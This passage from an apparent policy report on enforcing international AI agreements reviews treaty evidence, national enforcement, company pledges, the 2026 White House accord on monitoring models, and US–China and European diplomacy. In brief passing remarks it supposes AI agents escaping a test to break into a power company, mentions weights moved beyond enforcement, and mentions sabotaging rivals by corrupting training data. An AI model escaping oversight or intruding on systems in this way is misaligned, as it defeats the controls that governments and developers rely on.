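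Brundage thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. That supports inspection, but only as part of a bargain that the strongest countries want to keep. Force would be an even less reliable substitute with AI, because bombs can destroy a data centre but not copies of a model's weights that somebody has already moved elsewhere.

### Syria and Russia

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has strong formal inspection powers, including the power to begin a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 it suspended Syria's privileges for violating the ban on chemical weapons. Wasil writes that Russia supported Syria and the Security Council blocked stricter measures.

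In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops and then imposed sanctions. Russia also lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council. But when Wasil wrote in November 2024, the OPCW hadn't officially investigated the allegations. The inspection system therefore hadn't reached a finding, unlike in Syria, where inspectors had found a violation but a great power prevented a stronger response.

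An AI treaty would have this problem from the start, because the leading developers are in the United States and China, and both countries have a veto. Governments could instead respond to a violation by imposing sanctions, stopping exports of chips or chipmaking machines, or sabotaging the violator's training runs. Choussat and Khoja suggest secretly corrupting the training data. But a country under cyberattack may retaliate before it knows whether the attacker was enforcing a treaty or seeking an advantage.

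The most credible threat may be that the other side will resume its own training. Carrying it out requires no UN vote, and a similar threat backed the agreements under which American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades. But it deters only a government that would rather both sides stop than both race, so a government that expects to win the race has little to fear from it.

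### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Three cases are too few to show how treaties usually turn out. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones, which covered 53 treaties.

| Field | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Consistently produced the intended effects |
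| Environment | No measurable effect |
| Human rights | No measurable effect, and some harmful ones |
| Humanitarian crises | No measurable effect |
| Maritime issues | No measurable effect |
| Security | No measurable effect |

The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the studies. It was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments could gain diplomatic credit by signing it and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

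For treaties outside trade and finance, the review compared four features that negotiators can choose to include. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Only enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, seemed to help. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

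This seems to count strongly against an agency that can inspect but not punish, but the evidence that enforcement works is thin. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* (2022) reports that only two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. The finding depends on two environmental treaties, so it can't show whether penalties would make a security treaty work. Governments may also accept penalties mostly in agreements they already intend to keep, and some treaties may have seemed ineffective because researchers hadn't studied them well enough.

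The review supports a more modest conclusion, that oversight alone has no good record of changing what governments do. Trade treaties may work better because members can retaliate by withholding something valuable. The review didn't test that explanation, but if it is right, withholding chip exports, as in Belfield's proposal, or market access, as in Trager and colleagues' plan, is more promising than a referral to the Security Council. Both measures would still be weakest against the United States, which controls much of the chip supply and is one of the largest markets.

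### Enforcement without a new agency

The alternatives to a nuclear-style agency also have to pass both parts of the test.

| Approach | Who could notice a violation | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| International standards | Auditors who examine national regulators | Other countries, by refusing to trade |
| National licensing | Regulators, auditors and employees | Regulators and courts |
| Chip monitoring | Chipmakers, exporters and cloud companies | Exporters and cloud companies, by cutting off supply |
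| Coordinated testing | Evaluators with access to the model | Nobody, unless a law or contract acts on the results |

National law is the strongest option for enforcement. A company can't veto a fine, and a court can order it to hand over documents. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got two of Anthropic's models switched off within hours, which no international body could have done. But a regulator has no power over a developer that operates entirely abroad, and it may hesitate to punish a domestic company that the government sees as a national asset.

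Enforcement through chip monitoring is faster than going to court when the customer rents the chips, because the cloud company can end access the same day. When the customer owns the chips, the only penalty is to halt future deliveries, as in Belfield's plan, which takes longer to have an effect.

Penalties for frontier developers are still mostly a threat. The order against Anthropic was a national security measure, not a punishment for breaking a safety law. California's safety law is less than a year old, and New York's isn't yet in force. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach will be an early test of what courts are willing to do. Privacy regulators have been enforcing their rules for longer. In December 2024, Italy's privacy regulator announced a €15 million fine for OpenAI over its handling of personal data, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

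### Promises by AI companies

Many of the safety commitments AI companies have made are voluntary. In July 2023 several leading developers promised the Biden White House to test their models, share safety information and develop ways to identify AI-generated content, and more companies joined later. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 of the companies whether they would keep their promises, and only some said yes (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

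A review by MIT Technology Review earlier that year, which FedScoop summarises, found progress on several promises, including adversarial testing, cybersecurity and watermarks. Companies had more to do on publicly reporting their systems' capabilities and giving outsiders a way to report problems, two steps that would have made the other promises easier to check. It is unclear how much of the progress was due to the pledge, since companies have their own reasons to protect their computers and test their products.

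A company can also change a promise before keeping it becomes burdensome. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An auditor would have found no violation, because Anthropic changed the rule openly. Its reasoning resembles that of a government that won't stop unless its rivals do. Verification is supposed to solve this problem, but a company can't inspect its competitors.

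The most prominent recent promise is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

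That is a reasonable system for finding problems inside a company. But the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company's auditor may be much more thorough than another's. Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally set no deadlines for companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the signatories agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day.

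Outsiders should be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. They will have more trouble learning whether the auditor found anything serious because, under the accord, the reports go to the company's own board. If the board ignores them, the accord gives nobody the power to intervene.

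## Whether governments will agree in time

Inspectors can check AI projects only where governments let them in. As of the end of 2026, the American government rejects global regulation, and China has stayed out of the two declarations that other countries launched that autumn. Britain wants common principles that each country would apply for itself, while Finland and Norway lead a group willing to consider an agency. Even if they all agreed, they would still have to set up the institution, and past ones have taken from nine months to more than eleven years to set up.

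### How long earlier bodies took

| Institution | First proposal | Start | Time taken | Same pace from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | July 1989 | First recommendations, April 1990 | 9 months | June 2027 |
| ICAO | November 1944 | Convention in force, April 1947 | 29 months | February 2029 |
| IAEA | December 1953 | Statute in force, July 1957 | 43 months | April 2030 |
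| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | Treaty in force, March 1970 | 137 months | February 2038 |

The FATF was the quickest because it needed no treaty. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set it up at a summit in Paris, and officials from a few countries wrote recommendations that no country had to ratify.

Governments negotiated ICAO's convention in five weeks. A provisional organisation was at work by the middle of 1945, nearly two years before enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect. Governments moved this quickly partly because they postponed their argument over routes and fares, and partly because airlines couldn't fly abroad safely without common rules. The Soviet Union stayed away from the negotiations and didn't join until 1970.

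An American plan of 1946 for international ownership of dangerous nuclear work failed. President Eisenhower later asked for much less when he proposed the IAEA in a speech to the UN, and he offered countries nuclear materials and technology for peaceful use. The Soviet Union at first refused to take part unless the nuclear powers renounced their weapons, so the United States began drafting the agency's statute with its allies, and the Soviets joined the talks later. India and others then objected to safeguards that would burden poorer countries but not the nuclear powers. The agency opened in 1957 but didn't carry out its first inspection, of a small Norwegian reactor, until 1962.

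Ireland first suggested a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The biggest obstacle was an American plan to give West Germany and other allies a share in a NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union wouldn't accept. China's first nuclear test in 1964 gave both superpowers a stronger reason to agree. The United States dropped the plan, and in 1967 the two sides presented identical drafts. They left the article on inspections blank because some Western European governments wanted their own regional agency to do the inspecting.

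An AI body that wrote standards or collected incident reports could start quickly by putting off the hardest disputes. It could even begin without the United States or China, as ICAO began without the Soviet Union. An agency that inspected frontier developers would need both countries from the start, because most of those developers are American or Chinese.

### What could change during the negotiations

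Training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months, by the figure Ansari reported in April 2026. If that continued, it would grow during a negotiation by:

growth = 2^(months ÷ 6)

If compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow nearly threefold in nine months, 28-fold in 29 months and about 140-fold in 43 months, the time it took to set up the IAEA. A shortage of money, chips or electricity could slow the trend long before then. But even if compute doubled only once a year, it would grow twelvefold in those 43 months. Negotiators would therefore do better to agree on who may change a compute threshold than to spend years arguing about the number.

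AI capabilities also spread quickly. If a new model alarmed governments into starting talks, an open-weight model could match it in about four months at the recent pace. Even a body that worked as quickly as the FATF would not have written its first rules by then.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). One month doesn't establish a trend, and organisations may also have become more willing to blame AI. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that Burnham gave no breakdown of the reports.

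Governments are about to miss a deadline that campaigners set. In September 2025, more than 200 politicians, Nobel laureates and other experts asked them to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). These would be uses or abilities that every country forbids. As of early December 2026, governments hadn't agreed on any.

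### What Finland and Norway asked for

Press reports disagree about what the September 2026 declaration requests. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) describes a proposal to create an international body. The declaration itself, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office on 21 September, asks UN members only to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". The institution would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

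Countries can sign the declaration without committing themselves to an agency. It isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It is firmer about companies, calling for mandatory tests before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

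The confusion may come partly from the two leaders behind the idea. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also prefers something like the IAEA inside the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved. Støre hopes the G7 and G20 will take it up because they are more focused than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* ("22 states back call to keep artificial intelligence 'under human control'"), a Romanian summary of a Politico report.

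Reports also disagree about how many countries signed. The published list has 22 names. Finland appears twice, for its president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission:

22 names − 1 extra Finn − 1 for the Commission = 20 countries

The president's Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the same total. Politico seems to have reached its figure of 22 countries by counting each name as a country. A day after the launch, Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The difference could be a mistake or a late addition, since the declaration remained open to new signatories.

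The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India are not among them. The signatories could finance and staff an agency, but they couldn't give its inspectors access to OpenAI or DeepSeek.

### The United States and China

President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. He calls the technology almost completely good but says it has some bad elements and "we have to watch it". Vice-President JD Vance also warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry.

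At the Paris AI summit, 61 countries, including China, signed a statement on AI, but the United States and Britain refused, according to the Czech site Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* ("US and Britain did not sign AI declaration at Paris summit"). The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, thinks the American refusal probably had more to do with fear of Chinese competition.

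China has been more willing than the United States to endorse international cooperation in general terms. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. But the proposal focused on sharing AI's benefits and coordinating rules, not on opening Chinese companies to foreign inspectors. China's signature on the Paris statement is weak evidence that it would accept an inspection agency, because the statement required so little.

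#### From Washington to Shenzhen

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than either has with a larger group. Their economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week.

The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November. It also announced a direct channel for dealing with serious incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

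The White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a small reason not to rely on one government's account of what they agreed.

That warning applies more strongly to the next meeting, in November, when Trump went to Shenzhen for the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

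In November 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing that Xi and President Biden had agreed humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding Bessent described would cover far more decisions, but without a text it is hard to know what it requires. Suppose an AI system recommends 50 targets and an officer has ten minutes to approve them. A human is involved, but with 12 seconds for each target, the officer may do little more than press a button.

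Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI advice unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also says researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and these would help negotiators write such a definition.

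The incident channel is easier to put to use. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could quickly explain that the agents had escaped from a test. Beijing might not believe it, and neither government would have a neutral investigator to ask. But the channel could still give both sides more time before either retaliated, and it would need no inspectors.

These talks suggest that the Trump administration objects mainly to a global authority, and less to AI agreements in general. The Soviet Union and the United States limited their missiles through bilateral treaties, without creating an agency. If the two leading AI powers do the same, they could settle the most important questions without countries such as Finland and Norway.

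### Britain and France

Burnham told the UN in September that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, the main forum of large economies. He wants "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) ("Burnham announces AI alliance with US to protect 'critical infrastructure'").

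On 30 November he named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact. Its four principles, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), are:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

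AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The plan therefore starts with testing and national action and doesn't require a new agency.

Burnham hosts the G20 leaders on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after he announced the compact. At the recent rate of growth, training compute would quadruple in that time. AISI warned him in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though AISI was highly uncertain about this. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait for the summit, The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

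The response to the 2008 financial crisis is an encouraging example of how quickly governments can agree. G20 leaders met in Washington that November, and by April 2009 they had created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation. But they were improving an existing forum, and the crisis was already costing all their countries a great deal of money. The American government now resists the kind of agreement that Burnham wants.

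His officials seem to know this. One person familiar with the discussions told Politico that Britain needed something like a "coalition of the willing", according to a Greek summary by enikos.gr, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the willing' for AI"). Few people know what form the compact will take. Burnham will probably avoid a major announcement in Miami and begin private talks instead.

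A coalition could start without the United States or China, but it would face the same problem as the Finnish and Norwegian group. Britain could offer members AISI's knowledge, but it couldn't promise them early access to American models. AISI itself lost that access for a time in September.

France has tried bringing governments and companies together. On 9 November, President Macron held an online meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies also signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta. They agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and ways of shutting down their systems.

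All of those countries except France had signed the September declaration, so the second effort added only one government. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting without signing, and so did Bessent for the United States, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement contained no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

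| Government | What it supports | What it did not sign at launch |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary commitments and direct talks with China | Both autumn declarations |
| China | Direct talks and a cooperation organisation | Both autumn declarations |
| Britain | Common G20 principles and testing by AISI | Both autumn declarations |
| Japan | Technical cooperation between institutes | Both autumn declarations |
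| France | The Paris Call | The September declaration |
| Finland and Norway | Shared standards and study of a new institution | Neither |

The countries' efforts may be compatible. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce international cooperation, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. For example, the G20 could agree on a standard in 2027, and a later institution could check whether countries followed it.

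### The UN's timetable

The UN has a scientific panel on AI but no AI inspectorate. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and appointed its 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence on non-military AI and doesn't tell governments which policies to adopt. It has published its first thematic brief. Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts at frontier developers and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work, according to the Arabic news site El Balad.

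The AI panel could help settle an early objection to an agency, that governments don't agree on the threat. The UN's climate science panel has given governments a common body of evidence for decades, but they still disagree about who should act and who should pay. The AI panel's experts also depend on companies for much of what they need to know about unreleased models.

The UN's next scheduled meetings are a plenary on 15 December 2026 and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The Dialogue lets all UN members discuss AI, including the many countries outside the G20. But it ends with a summary by its chairs, so it can build support for an agency but cannot create one.

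Guterres wants a global framework by late 2027, but his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. The General Assembly could set up a committee to study an agency even if the United States objected, because no country has a veto there. But an inspection agency would still need the consent of the countries it would inspect.

### Whether national rules would lead to an agency

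Supporters of an agency disagree about whether smaller steps help. Belfield expects an agency to grow out of testing institutes and summits. National laws would prepare for it by requiring companies to keep records that inspectors could later examine, and by training people to examine them. Companies facing strict rules at home would also have a reason to want the same rules for foreign competitors.

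National regulation could make an international agreement harder to reach. Once a government has its own tests and regulator, ministers can say that they have dealt with the problem. Companies will object to a second group of inspectors. A government with early access to its own country's models may prefer to keep that advantage, as the White House tried to do in September. National systems could also diverge, making them harder to combine later.

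Some critics of the September declaration would give priority to national enforcement. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, says a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* ("Heads of state demand strict control of advanced AI"), on the Swiss site cash.ch, reports that he wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing AI and hacking laws now, with large fines or prison for executives. This would be faster than waiting for a global agreement, but it would not stop a developer in a country that declined to enforce its laws.

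The history of nuclear testing offers some support for both views. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had caused much of the public alarm, and the superpowers went on testing underground for decades. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force. But the 1963 agreement improved relations between Washington and Moscow, and five years later they and other governments completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

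The partial ban seems to have weakened the pressure for a full ban while helping with a related problem. National AI testing could do the same, because an international testing body would have less to add if every major country could test models well. But no national regulator can assure its government that a rival country is limiting its training runs, so governments would still have that reason to want an agency even if their domestic rules were good.

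Several events would make it more likely that national rules lead to an agency. G20 countries could write AISI's standards into law and let outsiders assess their enforcement. Congress could require independent audits, which would give the United States something to offer China in return for similar access. The two governments could agree in writing on which incidents they must report to each other, then find that they need a neutral party to check the reports.

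The opposite view would look stronger if the Manchester summit produced only principles that each country could interpret for itself, or if the United States and China handled every serious incident through their private channel. A year without a serious incident would also reduce the pressure on governments to agree, even if its absence was only luck.

A disaster could push governments to cooperate or to act alone. The 2008 financial crisis led them to cooperate within months. But in June 2026, when American officials decided that two AI models were dangerous, they cut off foreign users instead of consulting other governments. A shared response would be more likely if governments had already agreed who would investigate and what access the investigators would have.
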